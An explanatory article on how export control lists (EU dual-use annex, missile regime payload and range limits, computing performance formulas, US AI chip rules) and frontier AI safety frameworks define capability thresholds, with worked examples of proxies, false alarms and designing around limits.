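# How dual-use control lists and frontier safety frameworks define a dangerous capability threshold

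## How control lists and safety frameworks draw a line

A dual-use item is a good, a program or technical knowledge with both civilian and military or weapons uses. Governments mostly allow trade in these items but keep control lists, and an exporter needs a licence to send a listed item abroad. Many entries set a numerical threshold, such as how far a missile can fly or how fast a chip computes, so an exporter may need a licence for one item but not for another that is nearly identical.

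Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have been writing related rules for their own products, called frontier safety frameworks. A framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits the developer to test for them and strengthen its protections when a model has them. A capability threshold is the stated level of ability at which a control or a stronger safeguard takes effect. Export controls and safety frameworks came to apply to the same models in June 2026, when the US government issued an export order on two of the Claude models made by the AI company Anthropic.

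### The parts of a list entry

The European Union's dual-use list is Annex I to its dual-use regulation. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* gives one of the newer entries, 4A506, as an example. It covers quantum computers. The 4 stands for computers, one of ten categories that run from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace and propulsion (9). The A stands for equipment, while other letters stand for production tools, materials, software or technology. The last three digits usually show which international body agreed the control.

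Entry 4A506 opens with a description of the items it covers, which are quantum computers and their related assemblies and components. The description alone would cover even a university teaching device, so the entry adds control parameters, measurable properties whose values decide whether an item needs a licence. It combines two, the number of qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) and the error rate of a basic operation on a pair of them. In the 2025 text, the lowest tier covers machines with 34 to 99 qubits and an error rate of at most one in ten thousand. The maximum error rate for control rises with the qubit count, and machines with 2,000 or more qubits are controlled whatever their error rate. The entry can therefore treat a small, accurate machine and a large, noisy one alike, which it could not do with either parameter alone.

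Technical notes then specify how to measure. The notes for 4A506 define the error rate and limit the count to working qubits that an operator can control and connect, so that buyer, seller and customs officer arrive at the same figure. Other notes exempt harmless items. The firearms entry in the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) has a calibre limit, followed by exemptions for tools that slaughter or tranquillise animals, for rifles made before 1938 and for launchers that fire a tethered projectile no more than 500 metres. Definitions also narrow the controls on technology. Where an entry controls the technology "required" for an item, the word covers only the part "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels". Drawings for an ordinary casing therefore need no licence, even if the machine inside it does.

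If an item matches a list entry, the requirements for exporting it depend on the destination. Any export of an Annex I item from the EU needs an authorisation, as the software company AEB explains in *Check your material master*. A standing general authorisation covers most listed items bound for a few partner countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. For most other destinations, the exporter applies for a licence, and officials review the buyer and the stated use. In the United States, each list entry gives reasons for control, and a country chart shows which destinations require a licence for those reasons.

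### Who writes the lists

Most entries begin in one of four groups of supplier states, known as the multilateral export control regimes. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, gives their dates and remits in a backgrounder of June 2026:

| Regime | Began | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear equipment, materials and technology |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Items useful for chemical and biological weapons |
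| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and related items |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use items |

None of the four regimes rests on a treaty. Members negotiate common lists and guidelines, and each state then writes the lists into its own law. The European Commission does this roughly once a year with a regulation that replaces Annex I, and British ministers amend the UK lists by statutory instrument. The UK list prints the origin of a control beneath its number, with [M] for the missile regime and [W] for Wassenaar. Many states outside the regimes also copy the lists, so a limit that a few dozen governments agree on can govern trade well beyond their borders.

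All four regimes work by consensus. Wassenaar grew out of COCOM, through which Western states restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, Wassenaar's founders wanted to ease Russia's access to high technology. Russia is therefore one of the 42 participating states, any of which can block a change. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked the major proposals for new dual-use listings, including controls on quantum computers, chipmaking tools and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

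The blockage mostly keeps entirely new technologies off the lists, but members can still revise existing thresholds and remove entries. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment at their December 2025 meeting. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance.

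Governments that wanted the blocked controls adopted them on their own. France, Germany, the Netherlands and others wrote national lists that differed in wording and coverage, and Britain added its own entries in 2024. EU law gives the Commission only limited scope to list items that the regimes have not agreed on, as the law firm Covington explains in *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026). The Commission worked within that limit by listing items that had failed at Wassenaar but that the member states supported. These entries, which include 4A506, are called the "500 series" because their numbers are in the 500s. They took effect in the EU on 15 November 2025, and Britain brought in similar entries a month later. A second EU round, in force since 20 November 2026, widened the entries for integrated circuits (3A501) and chipmaking equipment (3B501).

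Pillsbury warns exporters that the EU, UK and US control lists are converging but still differ, so a firm has to classify the same product three times. SIPRI is concerned that large states weaken the legitimacy of the export control regimes when they use national lists as bargaining chips in trade disputes, because the regimes' controls apply whatever the buyer's nationality and rest on shared non-proliferation aims. If only some suppliers enforce a limit, buyers can also go to others, a problem that export officials call foreign availability.

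### Controls on items that are not listed

Any control list will miss some useful items that fall just under a limit or outside every category. Catch-all controls cover these gaps by requiring a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, an exporter needs an authorisation for an unlisted item if the authorities have told it that the item may be destined for, for example, a chemical weapons programme. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter itself has grounds to suspect such a use. According to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), Austria, Italy and Sweden have done so, while France, Germany and the Netherlands have not. An exporter that suspects a customer may therefore need a licence to sell it a pump from Italy but not from Germany, unless the German authorities step in.

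The US government can intervene by sending a named exporter an "is informed" letter, which says that a stated transaction now needs a licence. Officials can send one within days, without rewriting the control list. But the letter binds only the exporter it is addressed to, so a competitor that hasn't received one may keep selling. The government also doesn't have to publish the letter, and if it doesn't, outsiders cannot tell which transactions now need a licence.

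Catch-all controls and letters make it less profitable to design a product just under a limit. Both depend on someone knowing or suspecting where the item will end up.

### The parts of a safety framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks, and the first ones appeared in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve had done so by December 2025, and that nine of the twelve frameworks had explicit capability thresholds. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one, including how they define and assess their thresholds.

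Meta's framework of February 2025 shows the steps that safety frameworks usually follow. It starts with a risk domain, such as chemical and biological weapons, and describes an outcome to prevent, such as the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill. It then describes a threat scenario, meaning a concrete path to that outcome. In one scenario, small groups of such people become able to carry out complex laboratory protocols consistently. The company next identifies the model abilities that the scenario would depend on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example. The company then tests the model for those abilities and decides which safeguards it needs and whether to allow its release or further development. Meta undertook to stop development if it judged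 a model to have reached its "critical" level and could not reduce the risk.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers describing its own members' practice, most frameworks contain two thresholds in sequence. The first, an enabling capability threshold, is the point at which a model could contribute to extreme harm if released without extra protection. If a model crosses it, the developer must then test whether the model with its safeguards in place is safe enough to deploy or train further. The safeguards include measures against misuse by customers, such as refusing certain requests, and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

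"Dangerous" also needs a point of comparison. A developer can measure what a model adds to a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, or to everything available today, including competitors' models. The second method follows the real world more closely, but it permits what the Forum calls "risk creep", where a series of models each adds a little and none adds enough to cross a line. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably capable system without comparable protection. The company must then acknowledge the change publicly, confirm that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. Export officials apply the same reasoning when they consider foreign availability.

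Despite the resemblance, a government uses a control list to decide who may receive an item, without changing the item, while a developer uses a framework to decide what protections a model needs, often before offering it to customers worldwide. An exporter who misclassifies a product answers to a licensing authority, but under most frameworks the company that wants to release a model also decides whether it has reached the danger threshold.

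### Proxies, false alarms and misses

A qubit count and an exam score are both proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the risk a threshold is meant to track. A threshold based on a proxy can catch something harmless or miss something dangerous, and an invented example shows the arithmetic.

Suppose 100 models of industrial furnace are on sale and ten of them could harden parts for a weapon. The work requires high temperature, even heating and a clean atmosphere, but the last two are hard to check from a data sheet. The government therefore requires a licence for any furnace that can reach 2,000 °C. Twenty models can, including eight of the dangerous ten. The other twelve are false alarms, harmless furnaces that need licences. The two dangerous models with lower maximum temperatures are misses.

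| Situation | Models controlled | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line at 2,000 °C | 20 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Line at 1,800 °C | 35 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Line at 2,000 °C, after redesign | 17 | 5 | 12 | 5 |

Lowering the threshold to 1,800 °C removes the misses but doubles the false alarms, which increases paperwork and lost sales. No temperature threshold eliminates both errors, because temperature and danger are only partly correlated. A second parameter, such as evenness of heating, would help if inspectors could measure it.

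The last row shows what happens when manufacturers design around the rule. Three makers of dangerous furnaces cap their products at 1,990 °C. This lowers the temperature by half a per cent, too little to matter to a weapons programme, but the misses rise from two to five without anyone breaking the law. How well a limit works depends on what a designer must give up to stay below it. If the limit had been a temperature below which the hardening fails, the redesigned furnaces would have been useless for the weapon.

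Engineering progress also makes limits outdated. A figure that once distinguished military equipment comes to describe ordinary commercial goods, and false alarms increase. Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List*, another law firm's summary, notes that the Commission revised several numerical limits for this reason. Limits on processors have repeatedly needed raising.

### Three measures for AI models

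For AI models, there are three main candidates for the number. The first is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can calculate it before training begins, and to date models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that a compute threshold makes both kinds of error. Better training methods allow smaller models below the threshold to acquire harmful abilities, and evaluators may be overwhelmed by large models above it whose abilities are benign. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

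Benchmark results measure the danger more directly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so a threshold can be a plain number. METR notes that xAI and Magic, two of the twelve companies, rely heavily on such figures. But a score depends on how hard the tester tries. If the limit is 60 points, a model might score 55 when asked each question once and 66 when given software tools and several attempts. The effort to draw out a model's best performance is called elicitation. Weak elicitation can keep a model's score under the limit, much as the furnace capped at 1,990 °C stays under its threshold, but without anyone altering the product. In seven of the twelve frameworks METR surveyed, the company commits to testing in a way that avoids underestimating the model.

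The third basis is demonstrated uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. In a typical trial, one group works with the model and a comparable group works with only an internet connection. This is the closest of the three measures to the actual harm because it includes the human user and subtracts what a search engine already provides. The trials are slow and expensive, however, and even these trials must use a proxy task because researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon.

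Most frameworks describe their thresholds in words such as "meaningful uplift" without giving a figure. Microsoft's framework defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science of testing is young. A vague threshold has one advantage over a published number, which is that nobody can aim just below it. But it also lets the developer decide afterwards where the line was. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers.

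### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, while compute, benchmark scores and uplift concern the model or what people can do with it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that one is willing to accept. Other industries have such limits. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

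The distinction matters because the same capability can create different amounts of risk, as a second invented example shows. Suppose 100 groups a year attempt a certain attack, and a new model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.1 a year, an increase of 0.09. If only ten groups try, the increase is 0.009. A regulator who tolerates an increase of 0.05 would forbid an unprotected release in the first case and allow it in the second. Risk depends on the model's capability, the number of people with bad intentions, their access to the model, and society's defences.

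Koessler and colleagues agree that the risk threshold is better in principle. It avoids singling out a harmless capability, and it lets a company weigh cyberattacks and bioweapons on one scale. Because it is set in advance, it also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk its model poses is acceptable. Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risk well. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the necessary information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. In the invented case, an analyst who could not tell whether there were ten groups or a hundred could not say whether the model exceeded the limit.

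Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first state how much risk it would accept, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and use that map to work out the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company bases its day-to-day decisions mainly on it. Companies drawing up thresholds in 2024 seemed to Koessler and colleagues to focus mostly on whether a capability could cause disaster and much less on how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be.

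The opposite error is just as possible, and outsiders may be unable to tell which one a company has made. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out that a capability threshold implies a risk tolerance even if no one has written it down. They advise setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for estimation errors, which in the furnace market would mean choosing 1,800 °C and accepting more false alarms.

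Explicit risk limits would give a company a reason to underestimate risk, because its model releases would depend on the estimate. A calculation based on expert judgement leaves plenty of room to do so. One remedy Koessler and colleagues suggest is to have separate assessors each estimate the added risk at one stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent or releasing it, so that no single assessor supplies the total on which the decision depends.

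## Missile range and payload limits

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) defines its capability threshold by payload and range. The G7 countries announced the regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its strictest rules apply to Category I, which covers any complete system that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, as well as major parts such as rocket stages and guidance sets. The regime's control list, the *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), applies the same limits to ballistic missiles, space launchers, cruise missiles and drones. The regime exempts manned aircraft, although many of them can carry a nuclear bomb much farther than 300 km.

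### Where the numbers came from

The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime wanted to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995), a first-hand account by a US official, dates the American effort to late 1982. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal 1994) traces the range limit to the Soviet-designed Scud-B, which flew 300 km and was the most widely exported ballistic missile in history. The payload limit came from an intelligence estimate that a first-generation nuclear weapon would weigh at least 500 kg. France's first light warhead, tested in 1962, weighed about 1,500 kg, so the estimate allowed for new nuclear states building much lighter weapons.

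In 1992 the members extended the regime to missiles that could deliver chemical and biological weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* recounts. The payload limit did little to control these missiles, probably because chemical and biological weapons can be much lighter than the lightest nuclear bomb. A small drone with a sprayer could deliver a biological agent. A much lower payload limit would have covered many harmless aircraft, so the members added a rule about intent. If a government judges that a buyer means to use a missile to deliver weapons of mass destruction, it should presume against the sale, whatever the missile's size and whether or not the Annex lists it.

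Like a catch-all control, the intent rule depends on what officials know about the buyer. Two governments can agree on a missile's measurements and still disagree about what the buyer plans to do with it. Regulators can also look for physical signs of the use they fear. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) describes China's October 2026 controls, which cover drones with high-capacity aerosol dispensers.

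### What a presumption of denial means

Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, members apply "a strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, regardless of their purpose. A government may approve one only on "rare occasions", after obtaining binding promises from the recipient government, including a promise not to pass the item on. It must also take responsibility for ensuring that the recipient uses the item only as stated. The only outright ban, in force "until further notice", is on exporting factories for making Category I systems. Each member decides its own cases, and other members cannot veto its decisions.

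Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, compares the rule to the presumption of innocence, which sufficient evidence can overcome. Ford, then the US assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, was defending a decision to export more drones. He complained that most participants had come to treat the presumption against export as a prohibition. Exceptions have been made, mostly among close allies. The United States supplied Trident missiles to Britain and has exported Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy.

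Everything else on the list belongs to Category II, where governments have more discretion. It includes complete missiles and drones that can fly at least 300 km, regardless of payload. A missile that carries 200 kg for 400 km therefore still needs a licence, but the exporting government starts from a presumption of refusal only if it suspects the buyer wants the missile for weapons of mass destruction.

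### Trading payload for range

A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead. If officials relied on the advertised range, a manufacturer could fit a powerful missile with a heavy warhead, advertise a range of less than 300 km and leave the buyer to fit a lighter warhead. The Annex therefore requires governments to "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload, judging a system by what it could do if the user gave up some of one for more of the other.

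China's M-11 ballistic missile was the test case for these limits. Wolfsthal gives its reported range as 280 km with an 800 kg payload. China argued that the limits did not cover the missile because its range was under 300 km. The United States replied that the same missile would fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg payload.

A rough calculation supports the American position. A rocket's final speed *v* depends on the speed *u* of its exhaust and on how much of its mass is propellant:

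*v* = *u* × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass after the burn)

For ranges of a few hundred kilometres, the range is roughly *v*² ÷ *g*, where *v* is the final speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². *DF-11*, a profile of the missile by the think tank CSIS, gives a launch weight of 3,800 kg. The calculation assumes that this includes the 800 kg payload and that the exhaust leaves at 2,300 m/s, and it ignores air resistance and gravity during the burn. A range of 280 km then requires a final speed of about 1,660 m/s, which takes about 1,950 kg of propellant. The second column shows the same missile with the same propellant but 300 kg less payload.

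| | 800 kg payload | 500 kg payload |
|---|---|---|
| Mass at launch | 3,800 kg | 3,500 kg |
| Mass after the burn | 1,850 kg | 1,550 kg |
| Final speed | 1,660 m/s | 1,880 m/s |
| Range | 280 km | about 360 km |

The real figures would differ, but the margin is large. The missile belongs in Category I although its advertised range is under the limit.

The United States imposed sanctions on China in 1991 over missile transfers to Pakistan, and again in August 1993 over M-11 components. In October 1994 China accepted the American principle of "inherent capability". According to a US statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the principle covers any missile that could generate enough energy to deliver 500 kg at least 300 km, whatever combination of range and payload its maker has demonstrated or advertised. Wolfsthal noted, however, that no Chinese official ever admitted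 that the principle covered the M-11.

A rocket can also trade range for payload. A handbook written by the US government and published by the MTCR (2017) gives the example of a space launcher sold to put satellites of less than 500 kg into orbit. Reaching orbit takes far more energy than flying 300 km, so the same rocket might carry a much heavier load over the shorter distance.

The Annex's definitions close some other gaps. Officials calculate range with full tanks and the most favourable flight path. They disregard restrictions such as the reach of a radio link, so a drone maker can't get under the limit by fitting a short-range transmitter. For drones, range means one-way distance, so a surveillance drone designed to fly 200 km out and 200 km back has a range of 400 km.

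### Missiles sold just under the limit

Some manufacturers have kept the range of their missiles just below 300 km. China exports the CM-302 anti-ship missile with a stated range of 280 km. According to the defence website Quwa, the versions that China's own forces use reach 460 to 500 km and can carry a heavier warhead.

The best-known case is BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India and Russia developed jointly, with a stated range of 290 km. Russia belonged to the MTCR, but India at first did not. BrahMos carries a warhead of 200 to 300 kg, and a heavier load would shorten its range, so on its published figures the trade-off rule doesn't bring it into Category I. The 290 km figure also kept it out of Category II, where the 300 km limit applies whatever the payload. India joined the regime in June 2016 and tested a version with a range of about 450 km in March 2017. The short interval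 suggests that the partners had deliberately limited the range. If the original missile could already have flown farther on full tanks, its range under the Annex was more than 290 km, but other governments would have needed design data to show that.

Members have also disagreed about which missiles belong in Category I. In the late 1990s, Britain and France agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen, an export version of their Storm Shadow cruise missile. The United States objected that it was a Category I missile, but Britain and France went ahead, maintaining that the sale was consistent with their commitments. Cruise missiles leave more room for such disputes than rockets do, because a jet engine burns more fuel flying low to avoid radar than it does at high altitude, so one missile can have several accurate range figures. The current Annex bases range on the most fuel-efficient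 flight. It also counts fuzes, countermeasures and removable supports as payload, so a missile with a warhead of less than 500 kg can still reach the payload limit.

### Drones and the airspeed exception

The founders included drones in Category I when most drones were targets or reconnaissance aircraft. Large modern drones such as the American Reaper can meet both the range and payload limits, but their users want them mainly for surveillance and for strikes with small conventional weapons. Ford regarded these cases as false alarms. He argued that the presumption of denial gave the market to suppliers outside the regime, so the drones spread anyway, under looser supervision. The reported exporters include China and the United Arab Emirates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

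In March 2018 the United States proposed adding speed as a third parameter. Drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h would move to Category II, while cruise missiles would stay in Category I. It later offered to lower the limit to 700 km/h and exclude stealthy designs, but the members couldn't reach the required consensus. In July 2020 the United States adopted the 800 km/h limit on its own. Without changing the Annex, it announced that it would treat the presumption of denial as overcome for a selected group of drones below that speed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* names the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk as examples of drones under the limit.

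Ford justified the 800 km/h threshold on the grounds that known cruise missiles fly faster. But the US government's 2017 handbook lists cruising speeds for these missiles as low as Mach 0.5, about 610 km/h at sea level, so an official must decide whether an aircraft is a cruise missile before looking at its speed. The handbook's main distinction is that drones are reusable, but it notes that some users have fitted drones with warheads and flown them into targets, which makes them cruise missiles for that mission. Airspeed is also a weaker proxy for danger than payload and range, because a slow aircraft may be easier to shoot down but can still deliver the same 500 kg payload.

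It is uncertain whether the exception has made the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons more likely. The Congressional Research Service notes that two RAND reports played down the risk of governments or other groups turning drones into cruise missiles. It also cites Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, who warned that an exception for drones could become a precedent for relaxing controls on conventionally armed missiles.

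US policy has loosened further since then. A January 2025 memorandum gave officials more freedom to approve exports of Category I missiles, drones and space launchers to selected partners. In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, Van Diepen objects that other countries can claim the same discretion when they sell to America's adversaries. He also thinks that favouring space launchers weakens the long-standing US argument, used against the Iranian and North Korean programmes, that space launchers and ballistic missiles are interchangeable.

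In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports the same way it reviews fighter aircraft sales. The change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers, according to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025). Since the MTCR exempts manned aircraft, treating a drone like an F-16 goes further than moving it to Category II. The limits in the Annex are unchanged, but the United States no longer uses them to decide how to start its review of a drone export.

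A separate US rule of August 2026 concerns smaller drones, most of them civilian. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, the Commerce Department raised the flight-time threshold for the stricter controls from 30 minutes to three hours because the old limit covered most drones on the commercial market. China's new rules, in force since 18 November 2026, also use a three-hour threshold. The US rule keeps the MTCR's limits of 300 km and 500 kg.

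### Why the numbers have lasted

The 1987 limits are still in the Annex. Members do revise other entries, and in March 2024 they changed the one for maraging steel, a high-strength alloy. The missile limits have needed less revision because they measure something close to the feared use, carrying a heavy bomb to a distant target. Better electronics don't reduce the energy needed to move 500 kg over 300 km, and apart from space launchers there is little civilian demand for rockets that can do it. The flight-time limit, by contrast, was based on what commercial drones could do at the time, and newer drones soon exceeded it.

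Designing around the payload limit also makes a missile less useful for nuclear weapons. A manufacturer can cap a furnace at 1,990 °C without making it less useful to a weapons programme, but a missile that truly cannot carry 500 kg is a poor vehicle for a first nuclear bomb. The range limit is easier to design around. Physics determines how far a missile can fly, but it doesn't make 300 km more dangerous than 290 km, and a seller gives up very little by stopping 10 km short. The payload limit is only as good as the intelligence estimate behind it. If new nuclear states could build much lighter warheads, 500 kg would be too high.

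A more basic objection is that the limits track the wrong danger. Conventional missiles, including older and fairly simple types, have proved essential in recent wars, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium observes of Ukraine. The damage from a conventional warhead depends heavily on accuracy, and air defences can run out of interceptors when cheap weapons arrive in large numbers. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136 drone weighs about 200 kg and carries roughly 50 kg. Trading range for payload could not bring it into Category I, yet Russia has used thousands of such drones against Ukrainian cities.

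Category II covers part of this danger. It includes any drone that can fly 300 km, and the gyroscopes, accelerometers and navigation systems that make a weapon accurate. The US rule of August 2026 likewise keeps stricter controls on short-endurance drones that contain certain sensors, so that buyers can't get the sensors by stripping cheap aircraft. Neither measure subjects accurate conventional weapons to the presumption of denial that a heavier missile would face. Quantity is even harder to include in a list entry, because the threshold describes a single missile or drone. Officials can consider the size of an order when they review a licence, but an order for a thousand small drones doesn't count as a Category I system.

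## Processor speed limits, from Wassenaar's computers to US rules on AI chips

Ordinary computers have become thousands of times faster since 1987, when the missile limits began, so governments have had to revise their limits on computing speed far more often than the missile limits. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement changed the unit of measurement once and raised the limit many times, mostly to stop controlling computers that had become common. In October 2022 the United States added its own limit on the chips that train AI models. The US government has since both tightened and relaxed that limit, and chipmakers have designed products to stay under successive versions of it.

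### Two ways to rate a computer

Between 1991 and 2006, exporters rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula counted arithmetic on numbers of every length, but gave a 32-bit operation two-thirds as much credit as a 64-bit one. It then added up the processors' ratings, with discounts that depended on how the maker had connected the processors.

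By the early 2000s, CTP no longer ranked computers by their usefulness. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US dual-use controls, described the problems in its 2006 rule *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*. Cheap processors had gained multimedia instructions that do many small calculations at once, and counting these overstated the processors' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. Vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, were rated too low, although they mattered more for national security. Calculating some ratings also required trade secrets about a computer's design, and experts could still disagree about the result.

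The United States and Japan proposed a replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and the Wassenaar members adopted it in December 2005. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

*R* is the peak speed of each processor, in trillions of operations per second. *W* is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors get the higher weight because they come much closer to their peak speed in real work. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the 2006 limit was 0.75 WT. A vector machine reached that limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while any other machine reached it at 2.5 trillion.

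The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives worked examples for several computers of the time. The first two below use AMD processors with the same speed.

| Computer | Processors | Calculation | APP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-processor servers joined by Ethernet | 4,096 | 0.3 × 0.0052 × 4 | 0.006 WT |
| Cray XT3 | 4,096 | 0.3 × 0.0052 × 4,096 | 6.4 WT |
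| Cray X1E (vector) | 1,024 | 0.9 × 0.018 × 1,024 | 16.6 WT |

The XT3 is more than eight times over the limit, while the Ethernet cluster is far below it and would be even with a million processors. The formula adds processors together only if specially designed hardware connects them. For a cluster on a standard network, the exporter rates only the fastest single server. The thousandfold difference in rating exaggerates the advantage of a fast proprietary network, which makes a computer better at problems whose parts depend on each other. Clusters on standard networks were exempted mainly for practical reasons, since a limit that caught them would also have had to cover ordinary office servers.

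Officials had considered other measures, including a simple count of processors and formulas that took in the speed of the memory or of the connections. They rejected these because the terms were hard to define or because exporters would have needed even more confidential data. Under the guide, a rating should be easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. APP meets those conditions by ignoring memory. Unlike the missile regime, which judges a rocket by what it could do, APP rates a computer as shipped. If the maker can unlock more speed for a fee, the rating goes up only when the customer pays.

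### Why the limits kept rising

The basic US limit was 260 MTOPS until 1998, when it rose to 2,000. Many computers above the basic limit could still be exported without an individual licence, depending on the destination. The United States sorted countries into tiers. Tier 1 contained close allies, Tier 3 included China and Russia, and Tier 4 contained embargoed states. The table gives the fastest computer that a civilian buyer in a Tier 3 country could receive without an individual licence.

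| Date | Tier 3 limit |
|---|---|
| Before mid-1999 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| Mid-1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| March 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| Late 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| Early 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| By 2004 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT |

The MTOPS limit rose 27-fold in about five years. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) attributes the March 2000 increase to continuing progress in computer technology. Congress had slowed these changes by requiring the president to report each one to it in advance and then wait. The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) says that this requirement kept increases announced in August 2000 from fully taking effect until the next fiscal year. One provision still referred to 500 MTOPS in 2006 because officials had repeatedly overlooked it when they raised the main limit.

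Clusters were another reason to raise the limits. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a group of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer, as well as the traditional single machine. A buyer who could not get a licence for a supercomputer could buy the parts of a cluster separately.

Foreign availability was another reason the Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit at 0.75 WT, since Chinese clusters already appeared on the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers. But Dawning 4000A, the Chinese machine that entered the top ten in 2004, ran on American processors, from the same AMD family as those in the examples above. American exports of ordinary chips had therefore helped create the Chinese capacity that later justified a higher limit on whole computers.

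Officials set the limit for computer technology and software at 0.04 WT after asking chipmakers what they expected to have in production by the end of 2007. The fastest chip in the forecast scored 0.0384 WT, which left a margin of only 4 per cent. Wassenaar members kept raising the limit for complete computers, to 29 WT by 2018 and later to 70 WT. Under the same formula, a single Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores more than 10 WT, at least 13 times the 2006 limit for an entire computer.

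### Rating AI chips under entry 3A090

APP is of little use for controlling AI chips. Training a language model is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers are precise enough for this. A chip built only for such short numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it is. Officials dropped short operations from the computer formula in 2006 because counting them overstated the performance of cheap processors, but by 2022 these were the operations the US government most wanted to limit.

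The US government has worked to restrict China's access to advanced semiconductors since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The entry for AI chips, 3A090, dates from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which rewrote the entry a year later, explains that advanced chips train advanced AI models, which can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and surveillance systems. A chip's speed is at least two steps away from the harm, unlike a missile's payload, and most buyers of fast chips want them for ordinary business.

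The main parameter in 3A090 is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The exporter uses whichever bit length gives the highest result. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does on most data sheets. The formula excludes the doubled speed that makers often advertise for data with many zeros. Because speed is multiplied by bit length, a chip's TPP changes little between formats. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way.

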